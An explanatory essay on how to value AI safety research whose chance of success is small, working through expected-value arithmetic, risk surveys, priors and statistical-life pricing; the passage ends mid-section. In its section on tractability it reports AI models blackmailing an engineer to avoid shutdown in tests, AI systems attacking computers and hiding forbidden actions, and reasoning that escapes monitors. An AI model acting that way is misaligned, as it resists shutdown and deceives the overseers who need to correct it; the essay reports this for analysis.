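# How much AI safety research is worth when its chance of success is small

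## The question and the basic calculation

AI safety research studies how to build artificial intelligence that does what people want and does no serious harm. Part of the field concerns future AI systems more capable than any human, whose goals might conflict with human survival. Researchers disagree about how large that danger is, and nobody yet has a method that reliably removes it. A research programme to find one will probably fail, but some donors and researchers think it could still be worth billions of dollars, perhaps trillions. They argue this by multiplying three numbers.

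Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) debated whether to fund AI safety research that is unlikely to succeed. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared early work on AI safety tools to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the field, granted some of that. But he put the probability of dying in an AI disaster "in double digits", and said that the situation was "like having a terminal disease". Someone with a terminal disease may well pay for a treatment that works one time in a hundred, so a low chance of success isn't enough reason to reject the research. But the comparison doesn't show how much to pay, which we need numbers to work out.

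### The terms

*Friendly AI* is an older name for what writers now usually call *aligned AI*, which is highly capable AI whose goals and behaviour are reliably good for people. People around the Singularity Institute, a small Californian non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the older name. (The "singularity" is the point at which machines smarter than people start designing still smarter machines, and the future becomes very hard to predict.) In a fundraising appeal from the Singularity Institute (2011), the investor Peter Thiel described the aim as AI that is "friendly to humans rather than hostile".

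In the talk *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Salamon, one of the Institute's researchers, gave the standard argument of the time for why friendliness takes research. A very capable system will rearrange its surroundings to suit its goals. For most goals, the best arrangement of the available matter has no people in it. So a system not specifically designed to be safe would probably destroy us along the way, while one with the right goals could protect us from many other dangers. Salamon called designing such a system a tall order. Many people reject the middle step of this argument, and how far people accept it largely determines how big a risk they think there is to remove.

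An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. In *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described any risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability. A car theft is narrow in scope and mild in intensity, while an existential catastrophe is extreme in both, so even a small probability of one can matter a great deal.

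The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 1% chance of paying $1,000 and a 99% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of $10. *Willingness to pay* is the most that a person or a society would give up for a benefit. Someone who cares only about expected value would pay up to $10 for the ticket.

### The calculation

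Three quantities go into the basic calculation. The baseline risk, r, is the probability of an AI catastrophe if nobody funds the programme. The chance of success, q, is the probability that the programme removes that risk, given that the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. The stake, V, is the value of avoiding the catastrophe, in lives or in money. The most that the programme could be worth is then

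q × r × V

Suppose the baseline risk (r) is 10% and the programme has a 1% chance (q) of removing it. The programme therefore reduces the risk by q × r = 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, from 10% to 9.9%.

If the baseline risk from AI is 10%, a safety programme with a 1% chance of success lowers that risk by 0.1 percentage points. In nine cases out of ten the AI would have been harmless anyway, and the programme prevents harm in only one in a hundred of the remaining cases. It is easy to mistake this for a reduction of a full percentage point, partly because "the programme cuts the risk by 1%" has two readings. It is true if it means one hundredth of the existing risk, but overstates the reduction tenfold if it means one percentage point. The gap between the readings widens as the baseline risk falls, so at a baseline of 1% they differ by a factor of a hundred.

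The value of reducing a risk depends on what is at stake. About eight billion people are alive, so lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves eight million lives in expectation. To express the value in dollars, we can use one year of the world's economic output as a placeholder. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects this output at $126.3 trillion for 2026. Almost everyone would value human survival at more than that, but a concrete figure makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

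| Baseline risk (r) | Chance of success (q) | Risk afterwards | Fall in percentage points | Expected lives saved | Value if V is one year's world output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1% | 9.9% | 0.1 | 8 million | $126 billion |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 1 | 80 million | $1.26 trillion |
| 1% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.1 | 8 million | $126 billion |
| 1% | 1% | 0.99% | 0.01 | 800,000 | $12.6 billion |

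The first and third rows give the same value because a small chance of averting a large risk can be worth as much as a better chance of averting a small one. People who disagree sharply about AI can therefore value the research equally for quite different reasons.

These sums are ceilings on what is worth spending, not recommended budgets. Someone lost in a desert might pay $500 for a bottle of water, but it would make no sense to budget $500 a bottle when the shop charges $2. If a programme worth $126 billion costs $5 billion to run, the right amount to spend is $5 billion, and the remaining $121 billion is the gain. A society that paid the full ceiling would be no better off than if it had done nothing. The second $5 billion may also do much less than the first, once the best researchers have jobs and the best ideas have funding, and past some point another dollar buys less than a dollar's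 worth of safety. Knowing the ceiling does not help locate that point.

### Salamon's 7%

Anna Salamon gave an early public version of the calculation in the closing talk of the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference that the Singularity Institute hosted. Most of the talk was about method. People choose out of habit, Salamon argued, and would do better to write down rough numbers and multiply them. Then came the numbers for AI. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a post by someone whom the talk had inspired, lists four of them:

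- an 80% chance that somebody eventually builds advanced AI, before humanity dies out in some other way;
- an 80% chance that AI without safeguards kills everyone;
- a 40% chance that people manage to build safeguards;
- a 30% chance that current work is what saves us.

These multiply to 7.7%, which the talk gave as 7%. With about seven billion people alive at the time, that comes to roughly half a billion expected lives.

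The four factors don't correspond exactly to q and r. The first two give 64%, which is the risk from AI if nobody builds safeguards. The baseline risk, r, is lower because others might build them without the programme. If current work accounts for 30% of the 40%, others supply the remaining 28 percentage points, which makes r about 46% and q about one in six. The product is still 7.7%, but one in six is not a small chance of success. Salamon's calculation described a good bet against a huge danger, and the argument has to be stronger when q is 1% or far less.

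A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) attended the talk and found it underwhelming, writing that estimates of this kind always have something absurd about them and that these were "especially silly". The reporter also described the 7% as the risk from AI, and guessed that Salamon meant a 7% chance of the world ending. If the post has the factors right, that is a mistake, because the 7% was the chance that the work would save the world, q × r, and the risk itself was several times larger. A programme with a one-in-six chance of averting a 7% risk would reduce it by a little over one percentage point, not seven. Salamon apparently went through the figures quickly, and a listener who confuses the probabilities can be wrong by a large factor without noticing.

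The talk also estimated how many lives a donation would save. A commenter under the Singularity Institute's 2011 appeal quoted the transcript: "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." That is about eight lives per dollar, which is equivalent to each dollar reducing the probability of extinction by about one in a billion. One reader replied that they would donate if the figure was true. Another thought that a rough calculation with a result like that was probably wrong.

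Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but also said that the bargain seemed robust. Some years later, Salamon withdrew the claim of robustness, saying that the issue now looked more complicated, that the estimate was lower though still high, and that no particular calculation should be called robust.

Others reached similar figures by different methods and were uneasy about them. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* started from a 10% AI risk and imagined that one researcher, picked at random, decides the fate of humanity. It assumed that 30% of researchers ignored safety but would listen to a good argument, and that a graduate student costs $100,000 a year. It calculated that each dollar reduces the risk by three in a billion, and converted this to "a little over two" lives per dollar among the seven billion people then alive. Its author was immediately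 suspicious of so large a result. But three in a billion times seven billion is 21, so the post's figure was about ten times too small. The error didn't change the conclusion, because either figure is enormous. That is a little worrying, since it suggests that nobody was using the number to make a close decision.

The inputs are also uncertain. The post that lists Salamon's factors includes a second case, in which AI turns out to be messy and hard to prove things about. In that case, three of the four guesses are ten percentage points lower, and the product falls from 7.7% to 3.4%. So modest changes, of a size that nobody could defend or refute, cut the answer by more than half. One commenter went too far in calling statements like "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" "entirely devoid of content". I would have to be very sure of the opposite to ignore such a guess altogether.

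 A guess of 80% does at least rule out indifference. What it cannot do is support a result to within a factor of two.

### Tegmark's 1%

In 2013 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark proposed a simpler rule in *Life As We Know It*, a short essay for Edge. He thought that humanity spent less than a millionth of its resources on protecting its own future. He wrote that a singularity "could be the best or worst thing ever to happen", and that experts disagreed widely about whether one was coming. He argued that if there was even a 1% chance of one in our lifetime, it would be sensible to spend at least 1% of "our GDP" on working out what to do about it.

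GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. If "our" GDP means the world's, 1% is about $1.26 trillion, based on the IMF's figure for 2026. If it means US GDP, 1% is roughly a quarter of that.

The matching percentages make the rule sound like simple proportion, but nothing in logic ties a 1% chance to 1% of income. A 1% chance of rain does not justify spending 1% of one's salary on umbrellas. Tegmark offered the rule as a precaution and did not derive it. Read as a claim about expected value, though, it has a definite meaning. The spending breaks even when

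1% × effectiveness × stake = 1% × GDP

where effectiveness is the share of the stake that the research would secure if a singularity came. The 1% cancels, and what remains is that effectiveness times stake equals one year's GDP. If the research has a 1% chance of turning a disaster into a good outcome, the rule breaks even when the stake is a hundred years of GDP. If the chance is one in a thousand, the stake has to be a thousand years of GDP.

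Two details raise the required value of q × V. First, Tegmark's 1% is the chance of any singularity, good or bad, not the baseline risk r. If half of all singularities would go well without help, r is only 0.5%, and q × V has to reach two years' GDP. Second, a share of GDP usually means yearly spending. Thirty years at 1% cost about thirty times as much as one year, so q × V has to be about thirty times as large, ignoring growth and discounting. Anyone who values human survival at many centuries of output will still think the spending is worthwhile, unless they think the research has only a one-in-a-million chance of helping.

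The science-fiction author Bruce Sterling rejected the premise instead. Edge's *Hey, Let's Spend $400 Billion Researching "The Singularity"* quotes with approval a passage in which he wrote that computer hardware was not on a runaway course and that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. His objection is to the probability and does not affect the multiplication. Because Tegmark asked for a probability of only 1%, Sterling had to be more than 99% sure to escape the rule on these grounds.

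### What the multiplication hides

Most disagreement about AI safety spending is over things that q × r × V takes as given. The chance of success is the most obvious example. Salamon's one in six and a sceptic's one in a million give answers that differ by a factor of about 170,000, and the formula can't be used to decide between them.

Salamon measured the stake in lives and Tegmark measured it in GDP, so comparing them requires a price for a life, such as the value of a statistical life that US regulators use. The stake also depends on whose lives are counted. In *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Salamon listed the 6.7 billion people then alive "plus all potential progeny". Including those descendants can multiply V by a million or more, if humanity has a long future and future people count as much as people living now.

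Eight lives per dollar is an average, so using it for every dollar assumes that the hundred-millionth does as much good as the first. A funder deciding whether to give more needs to know how much the next dollar would reduce the risk, which may be very different from the average.

Multiplying a probability by a value, and spending up to the product, is one of several possible decision rules. It works well for insurers, who see thousands of similar cases and can rely on the average. A civilisation gets one attempt at surviving advanced AI, so it has no such average to rely on. Some philosophers also refuse to follow expected value when the probability is tiny and the value at stake is vast.

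## Estimating the chance that research succeeds

The chance of success, q, cannot be estimated from past successes and failures, because no earlier programme has tried to make smarter-than-human machines safe. People who want a figure usually list everything that would have to be true for the research to prevent a catastrophe, guess a probability for each item, and multiply the probabilities.

### A chain of five probabilities

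For a programme to prevent an AI catastrophe, five things have to hold:

1. Somebody builds advanced AI.
2. That AI would cause a catastrophe unless someone finds a way to make it safe.
3. Nobody outside the programme finds one.
4. The programme finds one in time.
5. The developers who matter adopt it.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier items. The first three describe a world that is heading for catastrophe if the programme goes unfunded, so their product is the baseline risk, r. The last two make up q. The order matters most for the fourth probability. A problem that everyone else has failed to solve is probably hard, so the programme should be less likely to solve it than to solve a problem of average difficulty.

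Here are three sets of illustrative guesses, with one year of world output as the placeholder for the stake.

| | Sceptical | Cautious | Generous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI arrives this century | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Catastrophic by default | 0.1% | 5% | 50% |
| Nobody else finds a solution | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| The programme finds one in time | 0.01% | 1% | 20% |
| Developers adopt it | 20% | 20% | 80% |
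| Baseline risk (r) | 0.005% | 0.25% | 24% |
| Chance of success (q) | 0.002% | 0.2% | 16% |
| Risk reduction (q × r) | 1 in a billion | 5 in a million | 3.8 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved | 8 | 40,000 | 300 million |
| Value | $126,000 | $630 million | $4.8 trillion |

The cautious and generous results differ by a factor of 7,600, or nearly four orders of magnitude. Including the sceptical column widens the range by almost four more. Taken individually, each of the cautious and generous guesses looks reasonable.

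Between those two columns, the chance of finding a solution accounts for a factor of 20, the chance of catastrophe by default for a factor of 10, and the chance that advanced AI arrives at all for less than two. Whether it arrives therefore has little effect on the difference between the columns, although its arrival date still matters because it determines how long researchers have.

Estimates from chains like this tend to be too low. Someone who splits a plan into ten steps and gives each a 50% chance gets about one in a thousand, whatever the plan is. People also forget that the probability of each step should assume the earlier steps succeeded. If researchers had a solution that anyone could check, developers would be much more likely to adopt it than a typical safety proposal. And a chain describes only one route to safety. A programme might fail to find a solution but show convincingly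 that the danger is real, which could persuade governments to stop the dangerous projects.

### What a guarantee would be

The fourth item depends on what counts as a solution. If a solution has to be a guarantee, the probability is close to zero.

Mathematical proof is the closest thing to a guarantee that anyone can offer. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proof is humanity's most powerful tool for making AI safe, and that too many researchers had resigned themselves to treating AI as a black box. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining proofs with scientific models of the world that the AI acts on. The British research agency ARIA took up the idea as one of its original areas, and moved it into a broader one in August 2026.

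MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) draws on cryptographers' decades of experience with "provable" security. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break a certain encryption scheme could also factor very large numbers. Mathematicians assume that such factoring is hard, but they haven't proved it. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the scheme much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's theorem was correct, but its definition of an attack didn't include this kind. Other attackers have read secrets from a computer's power consumption, which the usual proofs don't account for. Some proofs are also wrong. One group published a "provably secure" signature scheme in 2007, and another group broke it two years later. The four-page proof contained an error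 that nobody had spotted.

A proof can fail because it has a mistake in it, or because it proves the wrong thing. Computers have made the first kind of failure much rarer. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes using the company's AI model, Claude, to write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Work of this kind used to take years. Verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a particular library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Each of these conditions limits the guarantee, which doesn't cover longer inputs, for example.

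The second kind of failure remains. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who were writing for a company that sells verification, observed in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes the specification, the formal statement of what the software should do. Nobody can yet specify "does what people want" as exactly as a programmer can specify "no memory errors". To prove that a system harms nothing in the outside world, someone would first have to write down every kind of harm, including harm from a series of individually harmless actions. MIRI expected friendliness to be harder to specify than security because it involves so much philosophy. Easier proofs therefore help most with the parts of the problem that people already understood well.

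MIRI still wanted proofs because they give extra confidence. It summed up its position as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and added that without a proof it definitely wouldn't. The first claim seems right, but the second is a slogan about self-improving AI, and the post contains little argument for it.

Even if nobody will ever guarantee safe AI, the estimate q × r × V may change little, because research can also be valuable by removing part of the risk. If success removes only a share, s, of the risk, the expected fall in risk is q × s × r. A programme with a 1% chance of eliminating a 10% risk reduces it by 0.1 percentage points, and so does a programme with a 20% chance of cutting it by a twentieth. In q × r × V, q is therefore best read as the expected share of the baseline risk that the programme removes. Multiplying the probability of a modest success by the payoff from a complete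 one would overstate the benefit. For the second programme, it would give a reduction of 2 percentage points instead of 0.1.

Other catastrophes also reduce the value of success. Suppose that AI carries a 10% risk and that everything else, from nuclear war to engineered pandemics, carries an independent risk of 20% over the same period. Humanity then has a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8) of surviving both. Eliminating the AI risk raises that to 80%, a gain of 8 percentage points, compared with 10 if there were no other risks. That reduction of a fifth is small compared with the differences in the table. Success could also be worth more than 10 points, because aligned AI might protect people from other dangers, as Salamon suggested. If it also halved the other risks, the chance of survival would rise to 90%, a gain of 18 points.

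### How large the baseline risk is

Surveys are the usual source for r. The best-known is reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those it had contacted. Some were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was roughly three times as high. Others were asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%.

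Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second number should be smaller. Instead, the change of wording doubled the estimated risk, so the researchers were evidently not basing their answers on a settled view.

Professional forecasters give much lower numbers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament in which 169 people spent months forecasting and trying to persuade one another. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on shorter-range questions) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The debate hardly narrowed the gap. These figures differ from those of AI Impacts partly because the tournament's question covered only extinction, by a fixed date.

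Newer evidence suggests that experts are more worried, but it doesn't establish a probability. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. That idea is a large part of the standard argument for the danger, so many experts on both sides had apparently formed their opinions without it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, which someone could reasonably favour whether they put the risk at 2% or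 50%.

Individual researchers have been blunter. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone at ">10% within the next decade". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Shendruk objects that no data support such figures and that stating them as percentages makes them seem more authoritative than they are. This objection is fair, and people who choose to work on AI safety are also more likely than others to think the danger is large. But a lack of data is no reason to think the risk is near zero, and the superforecasters' 0.38% rests on judgement too. Shendruk's article later restates "within the next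 decade" as "by 2030", which applies the same probability to less than half the time.

These figures run from 0.4% to more than 10%, a factor of about 25. Respondents estimate the risk of a catastrophe given the safety research they expect, whereas r is the risk if the programme in question doesn't happen. The two are almost the same for one small programme, but for the whole field r could be much higher than any survey answer.

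### Evidence that the problem is tractable

Researchers have less evidence for estimating q, because it concerns systems that don't exist yet. They can measure how well their methods work on current models, and whether a method that fixes one kind of misbehaviour also fixes others. The second measurement matters more, because nobody can test every situation that a very capable system will meet, so a solution has to work in situations that its designers never tried.

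Models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to reduce such behaviour in an older Claude model. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

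They then tried training examples that were less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. These worked as well as their largest set of test-like examples, using one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did best on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on documents about the principles that Claude should follow, together with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results are encouraging for the fourth item in the chain, because they suggest that teaching a model reasons carries over further than training it on cases.

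In the same experiments, training on close copies of the test improved scores on that test but not results on the separate audits. A developer who did this and looked only at the test score would believe that the problem had gone away.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gave a gloomier account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies the internal workings of models, has shifted from a long-term attempt to understand them fully towards work that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may miss more. Another is that AI systems have attacked real people's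 computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training generalises well, while Lindsey described what usually happens. An estimate of q should probably give more weight to the usual case.

Both accounts concern today's models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. On that view, even excellent results now would change q only a little.

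AI has also started to do the research. Anthropic had nine Claude agents look for ways to train a model without correct answers so that it performs as well as one trained with them. In 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, the agents closed 97% of the gap in performance between the two. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave similar agents ten known faults to work on in small models, including deception and flattery, and the agents reduced all ten. Experienced researchers had also proposed methods for seven of the faults. On those seven, the best AI method beat the best human one, although the humans had no chance to revise theirs. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans.

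These faults all had good tests already. Chen and colleagues distinguish them from problems where people can't easily tell whether an answer is right, such as getting a model to reveal everything it knows. Those problems may be the ones that matter for very capable AI.

Cheap automated research raises the chance that a given budget finds a solution, but it also lowers the chance that nobody else finds one. A programme's value depends on the product of these two chances. If the programme's chance of success doubles from 1% to 2% while the chance that everyone else fails halves from 50% to 25%, a donor's money does no more good than before, even though the world is safer.

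### The early estimate per dollar

The estimate in *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, which should have come to 21 lives per dollar, is a useful test of all this, because readers took the model behind it apart in the comments. The money was to pay for 100 good papers, at $100,000 each, and so make it likelier that whoever built the first advanced AI would be careful. The risk removed per dollar is

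0.1 × 0.3 / (100 × $100,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁹

The result depends far more on two numbers that the formula leaves out than on the 10% for the AI risk and the 30% for the researchers open to persuasion, even though these look like the weak points. The formula assumes that a careful researcher always succeeds in making the AI safe and that nobody careless then builds it first, which amounts to setting the last two items in the chain to 100% for everyone persuaded.

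Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, disputed both assumptions. He argued that persuading the person who would have destroyed the world only passes the turn to the next person in line, unless someone solves the much harder problem of building a friendly AI. Another commenter estimated that the likelihood of someone else getting there first cut the chance of success by a factor of about 10, and that the difficulty of being careful in the right way cut it by a further factor of about 30. That leaves a chance of 10⁻¹¹ per dollar, or 0.07 lives, which is $14 a life. The post had said that only a further penalty of at least 1,000 would stop this from being an extraordinarily good deal, and its author couldn't find one, but readers found a penalty of about 300 within a day of discussion.

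A third commenter asked why anyone should accept the 10%, and suggested 0.000001% instead. That change alone lowers the estimate from 21 lives saved per dollar to one life per $480,000, which would make digging wells in Africa a much better use of money. Nobody in the thread could show that the lower figure was wrong. But it is far below even the superforecasters' later estimates, so surveys rule out at least some of the numbers a sceptic might pick.

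### Why the average matters and the median doesn't

The commenter got the factor of 30 by guessing how likely the researchers persuaded by the papers would be to make their AI safe. Perhaps 2% of them would have a 50% chance, 10% would have a 10% chance, and 88% would have about a 1% chance. The average chance is almost 3%, well above the typical researcher's 1%, and over a third of it comes from the top 2% of researchers.

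Uncertainty about q works in the same way. Suppose someone is 90% confident that a programme's chance of success is one in a million, but allows a 10% probability that it is 1%. The median is one in a million, but expected value depends on the mean, which is about 0.1%, a thousand times higher. The pessimistic estimate, though nine times more likely, contributes less than a thousandth of the mean, so it isn't worth arguing over whether it should be one in a million or one in a billion. The probability given to the optimistic estimate matters much more, since lowering it from 10% to 0.1% reduces the mean about ninetyfold.

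A small allowance for being wrong, though it sounds modest, can account for nearly all of the research's estimated value. This gives optimists an advantage they haven't necessarily earned. The allowance is also the hardest number to check, because people have little practice in telling a 1% doubt from a 0.01% one.

A second mistake is possible because q and r both depend on how hard the problem is. evhub reproduces a graph by Chris Olah, another Anthropic researcher, that shows views of AI safety as probability distributions over its difficulty. Suppose safety is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the baseline risk is 2% and the programme has a 20% chance of removing it. If it is hard, the risk is 80% and the programme has a 0.1% chance of removing it. The programme lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points in the easy world and by 0.08 in the hard one, an average of 0.24. Someone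 who averaged each number first would multiply a 41% risk by a 10% chance and get 4.1 points, which is seventeen times too high. By definition, q is the chance of success in worlds that would otherwise end in catastrophe, and most of those are hard worlds, so the correct q here is only 0.6%. People make the same mistake when they combine a pessimist's high r with an optimist's high q.

### Shrinking the estimate towards a prior

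Karnofsky made the best-known objection to calculations of this kind in an August 2011 post for GiveWell, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. A rough estimate is a noisy measurement, he argued, and a sensible person combines it with what they already believed about how much good such projects do. That earlier belief is the *prior*. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow bell curves, the combined figure is

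prior + w × (estimate − prior), where w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The noisier the estimate, the smaller the weight w, and the closer the answer stays to the prior.

This rule discounts large estimates especially heavily if their errors grow with their size. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X has a standard error of X, the combined estimate is X / (1 + X²). An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes 0.001. Past a certain point, the more good someone claims to do, the less a donor should expect. This gives formal support to the reader who thought a rough estimate of eight lives saved per dollar was probably wrong.

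The argument depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible before anyone has looked at the evidence. Charitable projects vary more than that, with some doing hundreds of times as much good as others, so it may be fairer to apply the rule to orders of magnitude. Suppose a good charity typically saves a life for $5,000, give or take one order of magnitude, and the figure of 21 lives per dollar could be off by two orders of magnitude. The estimate then gets a weight of one fifth. It is five orders of magnitude above the prior, so the central figure moves up by one order of magnitude, to one life per $500. The mean number of lives saved per dollar is higher still, at about one per $60.

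So shrinkage cuts the claimed figure by a factor of more than a thousand, but the research still looks better than an ordinary good charity. A sceptic can answer that speculative research belongs in a worse group than proven charities, or that the error is closer to four orders of magnitude. With an error of four, the weight on the claim is one seventeenth, and the central figure barely moves from the prior. Better evidence would raise that weight. Karnofsky's argument is hard to fault in principle, but applying it requires choosing a prior, and the two sides disagree about that too. Karnofsky later made AI risk a major focus of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell.

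### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a related problem with picking the option that has the highest estimate out of many. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option is likely to be one whose errors were favourable, so it will usually turn out worse than estimated. If 150 options were equally good and their estimates had random errors, the highest estimate would be too high by more than two and a half standard deviations of the error.

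Chen and colleagues ran into the curse themselves. They note that their best AI method's score is biased upwards because it was the top scorer out of roughly 150. As a partial remedy, they tested the winners on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvement held up on all ten faults. A donor who surveys dozens of causes and picks AI safety because it has the largest estimate has no such second test, and the causes with the vaguest estimates are also the most likely to top the list by accident.

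The usual correction is the shrinkage that Karnofsky recommended, with more of it for vaguer estimates. The curse is a reason to expect less from the winning option, but it is a reason to choose a different one only if the winner's estimate was noisier than the others, as the estimate for AI safety almost certainly was.

### Research that backfires

Research could also make a catastrophe more likely, whereas everything so far has assumed that at worst it has no effect. Methods that make a model obedient also make it more useful, which attracts money and speeds up development. The physicist Michael Nielsen has suggested that one of the biggest effects of worrying about AI risk was to help create the companies DeepMind and OpenAI. Partial fixes may give developers a false sense of safety, much as training on copies of the test would have misled Kutasov and colleagues if they had trusted the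 score. In 2011, commenters on *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* suggested that loud warnings might attract the military, and that careful teams that slowed down might hand the lead to reckless ones.

The arithmetic is less forgiving here than it looks. A programme can prevent a catastrophe only in a world that was heading for one, but it can cause one in any world that was otherwise safe. If h is the probability that it does so, the net fall in risk is

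q × r − h × (1 − r)

With a baseline risk of 10% and a 1% chance of success, the first term is 0.1 percentage points. If h is 0.5%, half the chance of success, the second term is 0.45 points, and the programme raises the risk overall. Safe worlds are nine times as common as doomed ones in this example, so h must be below about one in 900 for the programme to reduce the risk. A lower estimate of the baseline risk makes this limit stricter.

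One reply is that companies now spend so much on making AI more capable that a single safety programme can hardly change the pace. This argument is much stronger today than in 2011, when the field was small and a persuasive essay could bring a founder into it. It is weaker for a very large programme, or for one inside a leading AI company whose methods go straight into the next model. A funder would also need separate estimates of h for different kinds of project. It is hard to see how a project that looks for ways to detect deception could cause a disaster, but easy to see how one that makes AI agents more reliable at long tasks could, even if its staff think of it as safety work.

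## Putting a money value on the people alive today

One year of world output is an arbitrary price for human survival. Governments use a less arbitrary method to decide how much to spend on making roads, air and workplaces slightly safer. They multiply the number of deaths they expect to prevent by the *value of a statistical life* (VSL). The same method can price a small reduction in AI risk without any assumption about future generations.

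### What the value of a statistical life measures

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The VSL is then $10 million.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) describes how people trade money against small risks of death. In the example, nobody knows whose life the money saves, and nobody has offered $10 million for any particular person. Most people would refuse to sell their own life at any price, and few could raise $10 million to save it. The EPA once proposed renaming the VSL "value of mortality risk reduction" because the old name made it sound as if the agency's economists were putting a price on individual lives.

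Economists estimate the VSL mainly from wages. If a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more than a similar safe job, workers who take it are accepting $1,000 for that risk, which implies a VSL of $10 million. Purchases of bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags give similar evidence. Economists also use surveys that ask people what they would pay to lower their risk of death. US agencies rely mostly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

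The estimates vary a lot. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) cites a study of airbags and used-car prices that put the VSL at $9 million to $11 million, and a study of soldiers' decisions to re-enlist that put it at only $3 million to $4 million. Perhaps people who mind danger less are more likely to join the army. Workers may also misjudge how dangerous their jobs are, in which case we can learn little from their wages about how they value the true risk.

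US agencies now value a statistical life at about $14 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, with later updates) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because of inflation and rising incomes. The Department of Health and Human Services' *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives a central figure of $14.1 million and a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

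The method has political opponents. WBHM, an Alabama public radio station, reported in *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* that the EPA has stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting soot and ozone, saying the estimates are too uncertain. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's system for pricing health risks, told Newsday that valuing expected lives saved at zero was "unprecedented". If the EPA finds deaths from soot too uncertain to price, despite decades of health data linking soot to early deaths, it would probably not accept a price for deaths from AI.

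### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this standard test to a package of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They cite as a precedent a 2004 book in which the American judge Richard Posner used cost-benefit analysis on catastrophes.

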